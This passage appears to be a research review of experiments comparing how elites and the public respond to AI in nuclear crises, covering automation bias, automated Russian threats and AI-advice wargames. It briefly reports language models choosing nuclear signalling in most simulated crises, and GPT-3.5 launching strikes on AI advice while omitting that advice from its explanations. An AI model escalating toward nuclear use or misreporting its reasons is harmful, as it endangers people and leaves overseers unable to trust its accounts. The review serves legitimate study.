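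Expertise may be one reason officials pay less attention to public opinion. In *The Expertise Curse*, Pereira and Öhberg (2021) found that Swedish politicians with more expertise in a policy area were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them, whatever position the politicians held. This could simply mean that stubborn politicians become specialists. But in a second experiment, which *The Expertise Paradox* also reports, making politicians feel more expert increased their confidence. The second result is better evidence about cause because the researchers varied perceived expertise themselves.

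Officials may also be wrong about what the public thinks. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, with 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In a paired experiment, elites also underestimated how strongly the public responds to cues from international organisations.

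Leaders respond to what they believe the public will accept, which complicates the argument that public experiments are useful because public opinion constrains leaders. Ministers who expect outrage may reject an AI system's advice to back down, even if an experiment shows that citizens would forgive the government for following it.

### Office does not remove ordinary biases

Sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common errors as ordinary citizens in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), one of the studies in Kertzer's collection. Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to both groups and compared their choices. The politicians were more likely than citizens to stick with a failing course of action after investing in it, and more likely to choose a policy when the question presented it as the status quo. How the question framed gains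 and losses also strongly affected their willingness to take risks. These results count against part of a common assumption in the case for a gap, that elites are more careful or more principled than the public.

Politicians and citizens made the same kinds of mistake, but politicians made some of them more often or to a greater degree, so these findings don't quite support treating the two groups as interchangeable. Someone who had studied only citizens would have predicted the direction of these biases but underestimated their strength. In a crisis, a tendency to persist with a failing policy could matter more than any advantage politicians gain from experience.

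Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, found a closer match between politicians and the public on a different question, whether they would bend democratic rules to help their own party. Across five experiments, about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public considered policies that would weaken their political opponents. In the first three, Bram changed only whether the respondent's own party held the majority, which should make no difference to someone who cares only about the principle.

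Many politicians and citizens changed their answers to suit their party, and the two groups were similarly willing to entrench their party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. In the other two experiments, Bram measured what people would give up to stop an undemocratic policy. Local politicians seemed to care more about their party winning the next presidential election than about preventing a ban on their opponents running for statewide office. But they cared more about fair elections than about their own salaries.

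When Bram asked about minority rights in the abstract, politicians expressed a stronger commitment to them than the public did, as they had in decades of earlier surveys. The difference largely disappeared when respondents had to choose between a principle and a partisan advantage. Similarly, an official who says that humans must always make the final decision might still accept an AI's recommendation when rejecting it would have serious drawbacks. Researchers might detect this with a scenario that includes a specific recommendation, but would not with a general question about trust in AI.

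The study is limited as evidence about international crises because city councillors and state legislators rarely deal with foreign policy, and the partisan advantage that strongly motivates them may matter less when a missile warning arrives. Bram's results support the claim that holding office doesn't automatically make people more restrained, but they are weaker evidence about how a defence minister would judge an algorithm.

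### Does the general result cover machine advice?

The 26 studies in Kertzer's collection date from 2006 to 2021 and cover topics including newspaper opinion pieces, lobbying, electoral violence and counterterrorism. None appears to have tested advice from a machine or a decision to use nuclear weapons. Applying the result to AI advice therefore assumes that AI advice resembles the average topic in the collection, a substantial assumption when the topics are so varied.

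A few studies gave elites tasks close to their work. The officers in the counterterrorism experiment chose between security technologies, and a 2017 study by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues examined how national security professionals handle probability estimates. Guntermann and Lenz repeated part of their analysis without one very precise estimate from that study, to check that it didn't dominate the average. In another study, experienced Norwegian parliamentarians did worse than students in a lobbying game, so relevant experience can evidently change decisions without always improving them.

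The best clue to how elites might treat machine advice is the kind of treatment an experiment tests. Guntermann and Lenz expected smaller gaps between elites and the public when the treatment tested a well-established psychological bias, because both groups are already known to share these biases. Their results are consistent with this. Before correction for multiple tests, the gap was significant for 5 of the 24 pooled treatments that tested such a bias, compared with 27 of the other 66. With only 24 treatments testing a bias, the difference could be partly due to chance.

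If automation bias works like these other biases, for example because people rely on a machine to save themselves the effort of checking, it should affect officials too. Sheffer and colleagues' results suggest that it might affect them more. But whether people follow a machine's advice also depends on what they know about the machine and the task. A radar operator may recognise a false track that a citizen would accept, but a legislator with no technical training may be no better than the citizen at spotting it. Anyone who expects experienced elites to resist bad advice therefore needs to explain which experience would help them recognise it.

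The same wording may also mean different things to elites and the public. On reading that "an AI system" has detected a launch, a citizen may think of a chatbot, while an officer may think of a particular sensor network and its record of false alarms. A difference in treatment effects between the groups could then come from the systems they imagined rather than from how they treat advice. Describing the system's purpose, accuracy and past errors in the scenario would reduce this problem, but it would also give citizens information they would not normally have.

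## Are decisions about nuclear weapons an exception?

Elites and the public differ in how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This doesn't contradict Kertzer's general finding, which is about how the two groups react to a treatment rather than how willing they are overall. There is much less evidence on whether they react differently in a nuclear crisis. The few available results suggest that elites are reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that new information can change their answers.

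No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many scholars attribute this to a nuclear taboo, a widespread aversion to using such weapons at all. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes a rival view, that states follow a tradition of mutual restraint. If ordinary citizens have no strong aversion to nuclear use, restraint depends heavily on leaders.

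### How willing is the public?

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) reports an early survey experiment in which the American public showed only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Battistelli and Farruggia describe a later experiment, in which Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel a mock newspaper article. In the article, a terrorist group in Libya is preparing a chemical attack on the reader's capital, with an estimated 3,000 victims. A conventional strike has a 45% chance of destroying the target, and a nuclear strike has a 90% chance. Either strike would cause 2,700 casualties. French respondents were as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and Israelis were more willing.

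On these figures, the nuclear strike prevents an expected 0.90 × 3,000 = 2,700 casualties, and the conventional strike 0.45 × 3,000 = 1,350. Both strikes cause the same harm, so any reason to prefer the conventional one, such as a moral objection or the precedent for other nuclear states, must come from outside the figures. A citizen who takes the article at face value will tend to choose the nuclear strike, but a strategist who thinks of those reasons may reject it.

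Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland, two critics of these experiments, point out that ordinary polls find relatively strong opposition to nuclear use in France, Britain and the United States. Sagan and Valentino reply that their scenarios resemble the conditions in which leaders might consider a nuclear strike, and that respondents probably feel less urgency than people would in a real war. Battistelli and Farruggia think both methods are useful because polls record a detached opinion, while experiments record a more emotional attitude.

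Their own poll of 802 Italians in January 2025 found high opposition to nuclear use when the question gave no scenario. In that poll, 81% considered nuclear weapons fundamentally different from conventional ones and their use always wrong, while 10% thought their use appropriate in certain cases. UMass Amherst reports that in an American survey from June 2025, during the Israeli and US strikes on Iran, only 21% said that nuclear weapons should never be used. Another 47% would allow their use in "limited and extreme circumstances", a middle position that the Italian question did not offer. The countries differ too, but the wording alone could account for much of the contrast. A difference between elites and the public in their level of support is therefore informative only if both groups answered the same question.

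### American officers and strategists

In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran parallel experiments on the American public before and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, and on a group of senior US military officers and strategists after it began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, but the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant.

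The second public sample makes the comparison fairer because it was questioned during the war, as the officers were. If Logan had compared the officers only with people questioned before the invasion, the gap might have come from the war, which put Russian nuclear threats in the news. But the officers answered only once, so the design cannot show whether the war changed their views.

Logan's explanation is that the public seldom thinks about nuclear weapons and knows little about them. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Generational Attitudes in a New Nuclear Age* supports the second part, reporting that most Americans are unfamiliar with nuclear policy. People who have never thought about a nuclear strike have little to go on except the scenario they are given, and the scenario in the Libyan example makes a strong case for a strike.

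Logan tested the explanation by looking at differences within the public. People who knew more about nuclear weapons, or considered them a more important issue, were less likely to support using them, which made them more like the elites. The explanation predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, because nobody assigned these people their knowledge. Some may have read about nuclear weapons because they were already frightened of them, so their opposition may have come before their knowledge. A stronger test would be to teach a random half of a public sample about nuclear weapons and measure whether their support for using them fell towards the officers' level.

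Knowledge could also explain only part of the gap. Reweighting the public sample to match the officers' knowledge would show how much of the gap remains. Other factors, such as professional training or the kind of person who becomes an officer, could explain the rest.

Military experience alone may not change people's reasoning very much. *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024) reports on a survey of 750 US service members and veterans and 750 members of the general population, conducted that year by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to UMass Amherst, both groups most often gave environmental catastrophe and indiscriminate harm to civilians as the main reasons never to use nuclear weapons. Those with military training were more likely to mention the risk of nuclear retaliation, which fits the idea that expertise adds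 strategic reasons for restraint to the moral ones most people already have. But few veterans are policy elites, so the survey is better evidence about military service than about high office.

Logan's main result is a gap in levels, but the explanation also suggests a gap in treatment effects. In a 2025 study that CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes, Sagan and Valentino gave Americans competing messages for and against nuclear use. Messages that were novel and salient changed people's views. Nuclear strategists have already heard most of the arguments, so the same message should affect them less than it affects citizens.

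This prediction is more convincing for arguments than for events. An officer may learn nothing from a paragraph about radioactive fallout, but a report that 10,000 soldiers are about to die would be new information to anyone. An AI system's warning would also be new information, although an officer who knows how often such systems fail might give it less weight.

### German and British parliamentarians

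Politicians also differ from the public on nuclear weapons. *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2022) compared 2,020 German citizens with 101 members of the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, and found gaps on the use of nuclear weapons, the American promise to protect allies with them, the withdrawal of American weapons, and disarmament. Gaps on this many topics are unlikely to come from a quirk of one question.

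Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf (2024) found substantial gaps between British parliamentarians and citizens in support for both nuclear and chemical strikes (Peace Research Center Prague, *Research Article: Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*). The gap on chemical strikes suggests that the cause may not be specific to nuclear weapons. Politicians and citizens may differ in how they regard any notorious weapon, or in how comfortable they are endorsing its use in a survey. Differences in knowledge could still explain the gaps, but that explanation would have to cover chemical weapons too.

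Researchers may have found more level gaps than effect gaps partly because level gaps are easier to measure. With 2,020 citizens, 101 parliamentarians and evenly divided opinion, the margin of error for a level gap is about 10 percentage points either way. If the researchers split both samples between two versions of a scenario, the margin for the effect gap is about 20 points. A survey of this size could therefore show that parliamentarians were 15 points less willing than citizens to use nuclear weapons, but miss a 15-point difference in how the two groups reacted to a treatment.

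### Does public opinion move elites?

Even if elites and the public think differently, public opinion may affect what leaders do. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) tested two ways this could happen. Leaders might respond to public opinion once they are in office, or voters might select leaders who already share their views.

To test whether politicians respond to public opinion, researchers described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what they said about public opinion. The parliamentarians were more willing to use military force when the public was in favour, and they believed that going against public opinion would be politically very damaging. To test whether security policy affects how people vote, the researchers asked citizens in Israel and the United States to evaluate parties or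 candidates whose positions varied at random. Security policy mattered as much to their choices as economic and religious policy did.

In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) report a similar test of decisions about nuclear weapons. Their participants were UK parliamentarians and US and UK government employees in policy roles. Each participant considered three scenarios, in which the researchers varied how strongly the public supported a nuclear strike. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) gives the results for each scenario.

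| Scenario | Decision | Effect of public support |
|---|---|---|
| Iran carries out a chemical attack | Whether to use nuclear weapons first | Participants became more likely to endorse a strike and to expect their country to launch one |
| North Korea carries out a nuclear strike | Whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons | UK officials responded, but there was no significant effect on US officials or UK parliamentarians |
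| India and Pakistan are in a nuclear conflict | None: participants judged it from outside | All groups found India's nuclear threats more credible |

The Iranian scenario provides the clearest evidence that elites can change their minds about using nuclear weapons. Their support cannot have been too close to zero to change. The result also shows that learning what the public thinks can influence people with access to far more specialised advice, at least in a survey.

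The North Korean results are easy to misread. They do not show that UK officials pay more attention to the public than UK parliamentarians or US officials do. Suppose that public opinion affected all three groups equally, and that the study had a 50% chance of detecting the effect in each. The probability that exactly one group would show a significant effect is

3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 37.5%.

A mixed pattern would therefore be unsurprising even if the groups did not differ. If UK officials really were more responsive than parliamentarians, the difference would need explaining, because only parliamentarians have to win elections.

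Smetana and colleagues conclude that public opinion has a weaker effect on decisions to retaliate, and suggest that other considerations take over once someone has broken the nuclear taboo. Sukin goes further in an Oxford DPIR interview (*Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*), referring to the public's inability to act as a constraint in such cases. Her claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since public opinion did influence one of the three groups.

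### What the constraint argument can still support

These experiments strengthen one argument for studying public samples, which is that public opinion affects leaders. But they also suggest that public opinion often doesn't constrain decisions about nuclear weapons. It constrains leaders when they want to do something that the public opposes. If officials are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, as Logan found, public opinion is more likely to push them towards a strike or make them feel free to order one. In the Iranian scenario, public support made elites more willing to use nuclear weapons.

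The level of public support matters a great deal here because a prime minister will face more pressure to order a strike if 60% of voters want one than if 20% do. Polls and survey experiments give very different figures for this support, and leaders may respond to whichever they see.

The type of decision also matters. A leader considering a first strike after a chemical attack may have days to read polls, but one who hears that missiles are on their way may have only minutes. Smetana and colleagues found the least consistent effect of public opinion in the retaliation scenario, the closest of the three to a missile warning. In that scenario, however, North Korea had already struck, whereas a warning might be false.

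Voters could influence even a decision made in minutes if they had earlier elected a leader who shared their views on nuclear weapons. Tomz and colleagues' results make this plausible for security policy in general, but they do not show that voters know or ask how a candidate would respond to a machine's warning.

Participants in the three scenarios were not asked whether to back down from another state's nuclear threat, which is the choice in the experiment on automated threats. Evidence that public opinion affects decisions to attack makes an effect on decisions to back down more plausible, but the political consequences could differ. Voters might forgive a government for refusing to launch a nuclear strike but punish it for abandoning an ally.

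### When elite support is close to zero

A public sample may overstate how willing elites are to use nuclear weapons but still identify the features of a crisis that matter to them. Expected military deaths may well be one such feature. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a set of experiments with nearly 3,000 American participants, people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of US troop deaths rose. The researchers attribute support for nuclear strikes partly to ordinary psychological mechanisms such as psychic numbing, in which people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

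Elites can be expected to react in the same direction for two reasons. First, Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians share many common biases with the public. Second, the opponents of nuclear weapons in these experiments, like reluctant officials, started with little enthusiasm for a strike, yet the number of deaths still influenced them. The comparison is imperfect because a citizen may object to nuclear weapons on moral grounds and an officer on strategic ones. An officer might also see that a nuclear strike could lead to retaliation that would kill more troops than the strike saved.

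This reasoning becomes hard to test if almost no elites support a strike in any version of the scenario. Suppose higher expected casualties multiply the odds of supporting a nuclear strike by 1.5 in every group. The table shows how many respondents, split equally between two versions, a study would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Support with low casualties | Support with high casualties | Effect | Respondents needed |
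|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10 points | About 770 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points | About 1,800 |
| 2% | 3% | 1 point | About 8,100 |

At 2% support, the study would need more than 12 times as many participants as there are MPs in the House of Commons. A survey of 100 MPs would probably find no more than two supporters in each version, whether or not casualties affected support.

The same problem can occur at the other extreme. If nearly every official would retaliate after a nuclear attack, public support could hardly increase the number who would. Either limit could help explain a weak effect of public opinion in the North Korean scenario, so the level of support in each group matters when interpreting that effect.

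Researchers can avoid some of these limits by asking respondents about something other than their own support for a strike. Smetana and colleagues also asked whether participants expected their country to use nuclear weapons and whether India's threats were credible. An official who would never endorse a nuclear strike may still think that another government would launch one, and may become more or less sure of this as details of the crisis change.

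## What have experiments on AI in a nuclear crisis found among MPs and the public?

Schwartz and Horowitz presented almost the same nuclear crisis to members of the British public and to MPs. The public found a Russian nuclear threat more believable when a computer would decide whether to carry it out. MPs did not, but both groups became less willing to defy the threat. The AI in this scenario belongs to Russia and does not advise anyone. The few experiments in which people do receive AI advice in a nuclear crisis have sampled other groups.

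### Why a leader might automate a threat

It is hard to convincingly threaten a nuclear power with nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the chance to back down, since the computer will launch even if a nuclear strike would be suicidal.

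The Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch nuclear weapons during the Cold War with a system known as Dead Hand. Once activated, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker, who still made the final choice.

Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that full automation would make a threat more credible, meaning people would see a higher chance of nuclear use if their side crossed the red line. They also expected it to make the threat more effective, meaning people would be less willing to cross that line. Finally, they expected it to raise fears of an accidental launch.

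### Putin or a computer

In the Estonia scenario, Putin threatens a nuclear strike on Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch the strike automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is switched on.

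That confirmation makes the test cleaner but also more likely to support the theory, because a real government would have to work out whether the machine existed, and Russia would have a reason to bluff.

The researchers questioned 800 British citizens in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. Each citizen read only one of the two versions. For the second study, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might allow a human to override it. In October 2024, they used this milder wording with 117 MPs, who read both versions in random order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 67% of these MPs were Labour and 18% Conservative, close to the parties' actual shares of 61% and 18.6%.

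| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | +12.3 points | Significant increase | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than +13 points | Significant increase | +1.6 points, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Significant decrease | Decrease, not significant | −9 points |

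In the first public study, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Overall support for crossing it differed much less, ranging from 42% to 47%. Much of the effect may therefore have come from people who already had doubts becoming more firmly opposed.

Automation did not significantly change how threatening the public considered Russia, or its views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Respondents already saw Russia as a serious threat, and few wanted Britain to disarm, so there was little room for opinions to change. The researchers did not ask the MPs these questions.

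### Ten or eleven MPs

MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin kept control and 39.1% when the computer had it. They put the risk of an accident at 26.3% and 28.2%, respectively. Only their willingness to cross the red line clearly changed.

A change of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people. On the original seven-point scale, the average shift was 0.18 points, or about 21 steps in total. The result looks larger as a percentage because the researchers also divided the scale into support and everything else, so an MP who moves one step, from mild support to neutrality, counts as having changed their answer completely.

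The evidence for the shift is also fairly weak. Schwartz and Horowitz report a p-value of about 0.02 for the nine-point difference, but they tested three outcomes on the MPs, and a strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017. In the earlier version of the paper, they report a p-value of about 0.04 for the shift on the full scale and say they tested whether differences were greater than zero. If that means the tests were one-sided, a two-sided test would give about 0.08. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a result, but a second sample of MPs could easily show a much smaller shift.

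### Did MPs really react differently?

Schwartz and Horowitz caution that the samples are hard to compare because the study designs differ. They do not formally test whether the effects differ between the samples, but their published figures allow a rough check.

The effect of automation on perceived nuclear use was 12.3 points among the public in the first study and 0.6 points among MPs, which leaves an effect gap of 11.7 points. The public result had a p-value below 0.001, so its standard error can have been no more than about 3.7 points. The MPs' standard error is not given. However, their estimates rose by a statistically significant 3.6 points when Putin's threat changed from a vague warning to an explicit nuclear one. This implies a standard error of no more than about 2.2 points for that comparison. If their comparison of the two explicit threats was at least as precise, the standard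 error of the gap was at most

√(3.7² + 2.2²) ≈ 4.3 points.

The gap is about 2.7 times this figure, which is more than chance would normally produce. So the MPs probably did respond differently to the question about credibility, even though there were only 117 of them.

For the red line, the same check does not show a clear difference between MPs and the public. Automation reduced support for crossing it by about five points among the public and nine among MPs. The four-point gap has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the two groups may have reacted identically. A prediction of the MPs' reactions based on the first public study would have been right about the direction of their policy choice but wrong about the belief that was supposed to explain it.

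The milder wording probably doesn't explain the gap in credibility, because the public still reacted to it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report an effect of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, apparently in the second study.

The difference in design is harder to rule out as an explanation. An MP who had just put the risk at 40% may have repeated the number to appear consistent. But the same pressure should have discouraged MPs from changing their position on the red line, and some of them did change it. Because the replication files are public, another researcher could investigate this by using only MPs' answers to the version they read first, and comparing the two resulting groups of about 58. If MPs' estimates had a standard deviation of 30 points, that comparison would have about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the public's.

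Differences in knowledge or ideology don't obviously explain the gap either. Among the public, the effects did not vary consistently with hawkishness, support for NATO, or how much people thought they knew about AI and international relations. Reweighting the citizens to resemble MPs on these traits would therefore hardly change the prediction. However, people are often poor judges of their own knowledge, which weakens this argument.

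### Why back down from a threat that is no more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public and have more faith in it, although they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. That could explain why automation did not raise the MPs' estimates, but not why the MPs became less willing to fight. The researchers offer two possible reasons for the drop in willingness.

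One possible explanation is uncertainty. An MP might give a best guess of 39% in both versions but be much less sure of it when a computer is in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the resulting caution to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite loss is worth avoiding.

The wager cannot explain why MPs treated the two threats differently. If nuclear war counts as an infinite loss, a 39% chance of it is reason enough to back down whoever controls the weapons. Uncertainty about the odds also wouldn't matter to someone who simply weighed outcomes by their probability. On that calculation, a risk known to be 39% is as bad as one that could be anything from 10% to 70% but averages 39%. Uncertainty could explain the difference only if MPs dislike unknown odds in themselves, as many people do. Asking them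 for a range as well as a best guess would show whether automation made them less certain.

The other suggested reason is political: MPs may have thought they could more easily defend a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to another threat from Putin. This fits evidence from Smetana and colleagues that public opinion influences British parliamentarians' views on nuclear use. But citizens in the first study, who had no voters to answer to, also became less willing to cross the red line. Researchers could test the political explanation by telling some MPs that their decision would remain secret. If the effect of automation disappeared for those MPs, the explanation would look much stronger.

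A third possibility concerns how bad a nuclear attack would be. An MP could consider a first launch equally likely in both versions and still fear that a computer would be harder to stop afterwards. The survey could not detect this because the researchers asked only for the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon.

The public's answers also suggest that credibility explains only part of the effect. In the first study, it accounted for a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to cross the red line, according to a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers randomised the threat but not the belief. Still, citizens and MPs may have shared some reasons for backing down, and citizens may have had an additional one.

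### An enemy's machine is not an adviser

In the scenario, MPs predict what an enemy's machine will do. They never receive an assessment from their own side's AI that they could accept or reject, so these findings don't measure how they would treat its recommendations. The scenario also has no correct answer, so it cannot reveal automation bias or algorithm aversion.

The question about accidents comes closest, because it concerns how reliable people think a machine is. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may be more confident than the public that a state would test such a system thoroughly before using it. But the human alternative was Putin, so an MP who thinks he is reckless could see little difference between him and the machine without having much faith in computers. The same MP might trust a British intelligence analyst far more than a British algorithm.

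In a 2023 game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, the adversary also had AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly varied whether the players' intelligence briefing covered how much AI the rival had. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

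The choices did not differ significantly between the two groups, and over 60% of the players in each combined several kinds of response. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with 29 players, the game could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their decisions were not fully independent and the effective sample was smaller than 29.

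### When the machine recommends a strike

An undergraduate thesis directly tested AI advice on 113 people, most of whom had no relevant expertise. They played American decision-makers in five imaginary crises with North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

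The first four crises were practice. Participants saw what North Korea had done after each decision, so they could learn how reliable the indicators were. One group worked without AI. A second received risk assessments alongside the indicators, supposedly from a specialised language model, and these were reliable in all four crises. A third received the same kind of assessment, but in one practice crisis the AI gave an absurdly high estimate when the risk was low.

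In the fifth crisis, the indicators pointed to a low risk, but the AI reported a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Share that launched a strike |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

Among the 113 participants, these percentages correspond to 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. Reliable AI raised the share launching a strike by about 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

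The participants could see evidence that contradicted the machine and knew that it had used the same 25 indicators, so following it looks like automation bias even on the stricter definition that Jovchevski and colleagues prefer. A participant could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk because a system that had made four correct assessments might weigh the indicators better than a person with less than two minutes to read them, but that is a much weaker reason to start a nuclear war.

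The experiment had no group that received the assessment from a person, so it cannot measure a source effect.

The third group's result is encouraging, since a single failure during practice seems to have made people check the AI's advice against the evidence. However, the AI made the same kind of mistake in practice as in the final crisis, giving a high estimate when the risk was low. People may have learned to recognise that error but might still miss a different one, such as a failure to warn of a real attack.

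The result could be stronger or weaker among officials. They would probably take more care over a real decision than volunteers take over a survey, and they may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under far more stress, and an officer who had seen a system perform well for years could find its failure harder to imagine than someone who had seen it work four times.

### Who else have researchers sampled?

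Tabletop exercises have involved people closer to security policy, but their results are less clear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes an exercise on the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Its players had more confidence in human sources of decision support than in machines, and research participants often discounted the output of AI tools. This seems to contradict the thesis, but people who say they distrust a machine may still follow its advice, and the players did not have the same chance to build trust through repeated success.

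Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a later workshop in which strategic analysts, former military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and policy professionals played through a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants accepted AI outputs that supported their existing views and dismissed those that did not. If senior officials behave in the same way, an experiment in which the AI always recommends a strike will find that hawks defer to the AI and doves resist it, and averaging their responses could hide both effects.

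The workshop raises this idea but is a weak test of it. Every group played first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation, and finally with AI warnings about possible bias. Because the order never changed, any improvement in the last round could have come from practice.

Much of the newest research has no human participants. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether a model's recommendation depends on the language of the question, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) compares leading models' tendencies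 on escalation, proliferation and arms control. Such studies can show what advice a leader might receive, but not whether the leader would take it.

Models are also unreliable substitutes for human participants. The thesis tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on its five crises, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched a strike in the final crisis. With advice from a reliable system, GPT-4 launched in 40% of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90%, compared with 31.4% of people. The advice shifted both models in the same direction as people, but it shifted GPT-3.5 much more. GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI's advice in its explanations for five of its nine launches.

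Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues that good data on AI and nuclear risk are still hard to produce, and calls for simplified wargames that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times with and without AI support. In the meantime, a parliamentary survey would be a practical start. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the thesis, a study comparing reliable AI with no AI would need about 96 people, fewer than the 117 MPs whom Schwartz and Horowitz recruited. If MPs were more reluctant to strike, with only 3% doing so without AI, and AI advice multiplied their odds of striking by the same factor as in the thesis, the study would need about 235 people.

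## Do future officers follow machine advice more or less than the public?

Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point follow wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as young, university-educated members of the public. But they are also less willing to change their minds after hearing from a human analyst, so they seem wary of advice in general and not of machines in particular.

Kahn and colleagues gave cadets the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given to the public. The task has right answers, unlike a nuclear scenario, so it can reveal both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

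### The aircraft task

Respondents decide whether an aircraft belongs to their own country's military or an adversary's. The two sides' aircraft differ in the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Respondents first practise on five aircraft, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learn after each one whether they were right.

Ten test rounds follow, five easier and then five harder. Respondents have seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, which is partly hidden in the picture. In the easier rounds, they can still identify it by comparing it with a guide. In the harder rounds, one of the three features may be completely hidden, so they cannot always check the advice.

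After the first answer, a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offers an identification, which may be right or wrong. The researchers describe this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". These variations make eight combinations. The respondent then sees their first answer again and gives a final one. In a ninth condition, the team cannot reach the respondent, and the first answer is final. The condition varies at random from round to round, so the same person may get advice from an algorithm in one round and a human in the next.

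The main outcome is switching, or changing one's answer after receiving advice. The switching rate alone cannot show automation bias, because it counts both people who correct a mistake and people who are misled by the advice.

### What 9,000 members of the public did

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the roughly 80,000 rounds in which they received advice.

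After advice from an AI, people switched their answers 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, and 1.7 points more often when the AI had been extensively tested. Each extra correct answer in practice reduced switching by about one point. People switched most often after advice from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may trust even an unfinished algorithm more than an untrained person.

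One of their regressions appears to show a substantial source effect, with AI advice raising switching by 4.5 points. However, the comparison group includes about 10,000 rounds without any advice, in which nobody could switch. Suppose people switched 23% of the time after either kind of advice. The average across the rounds with human advice and the rounds with none would then be

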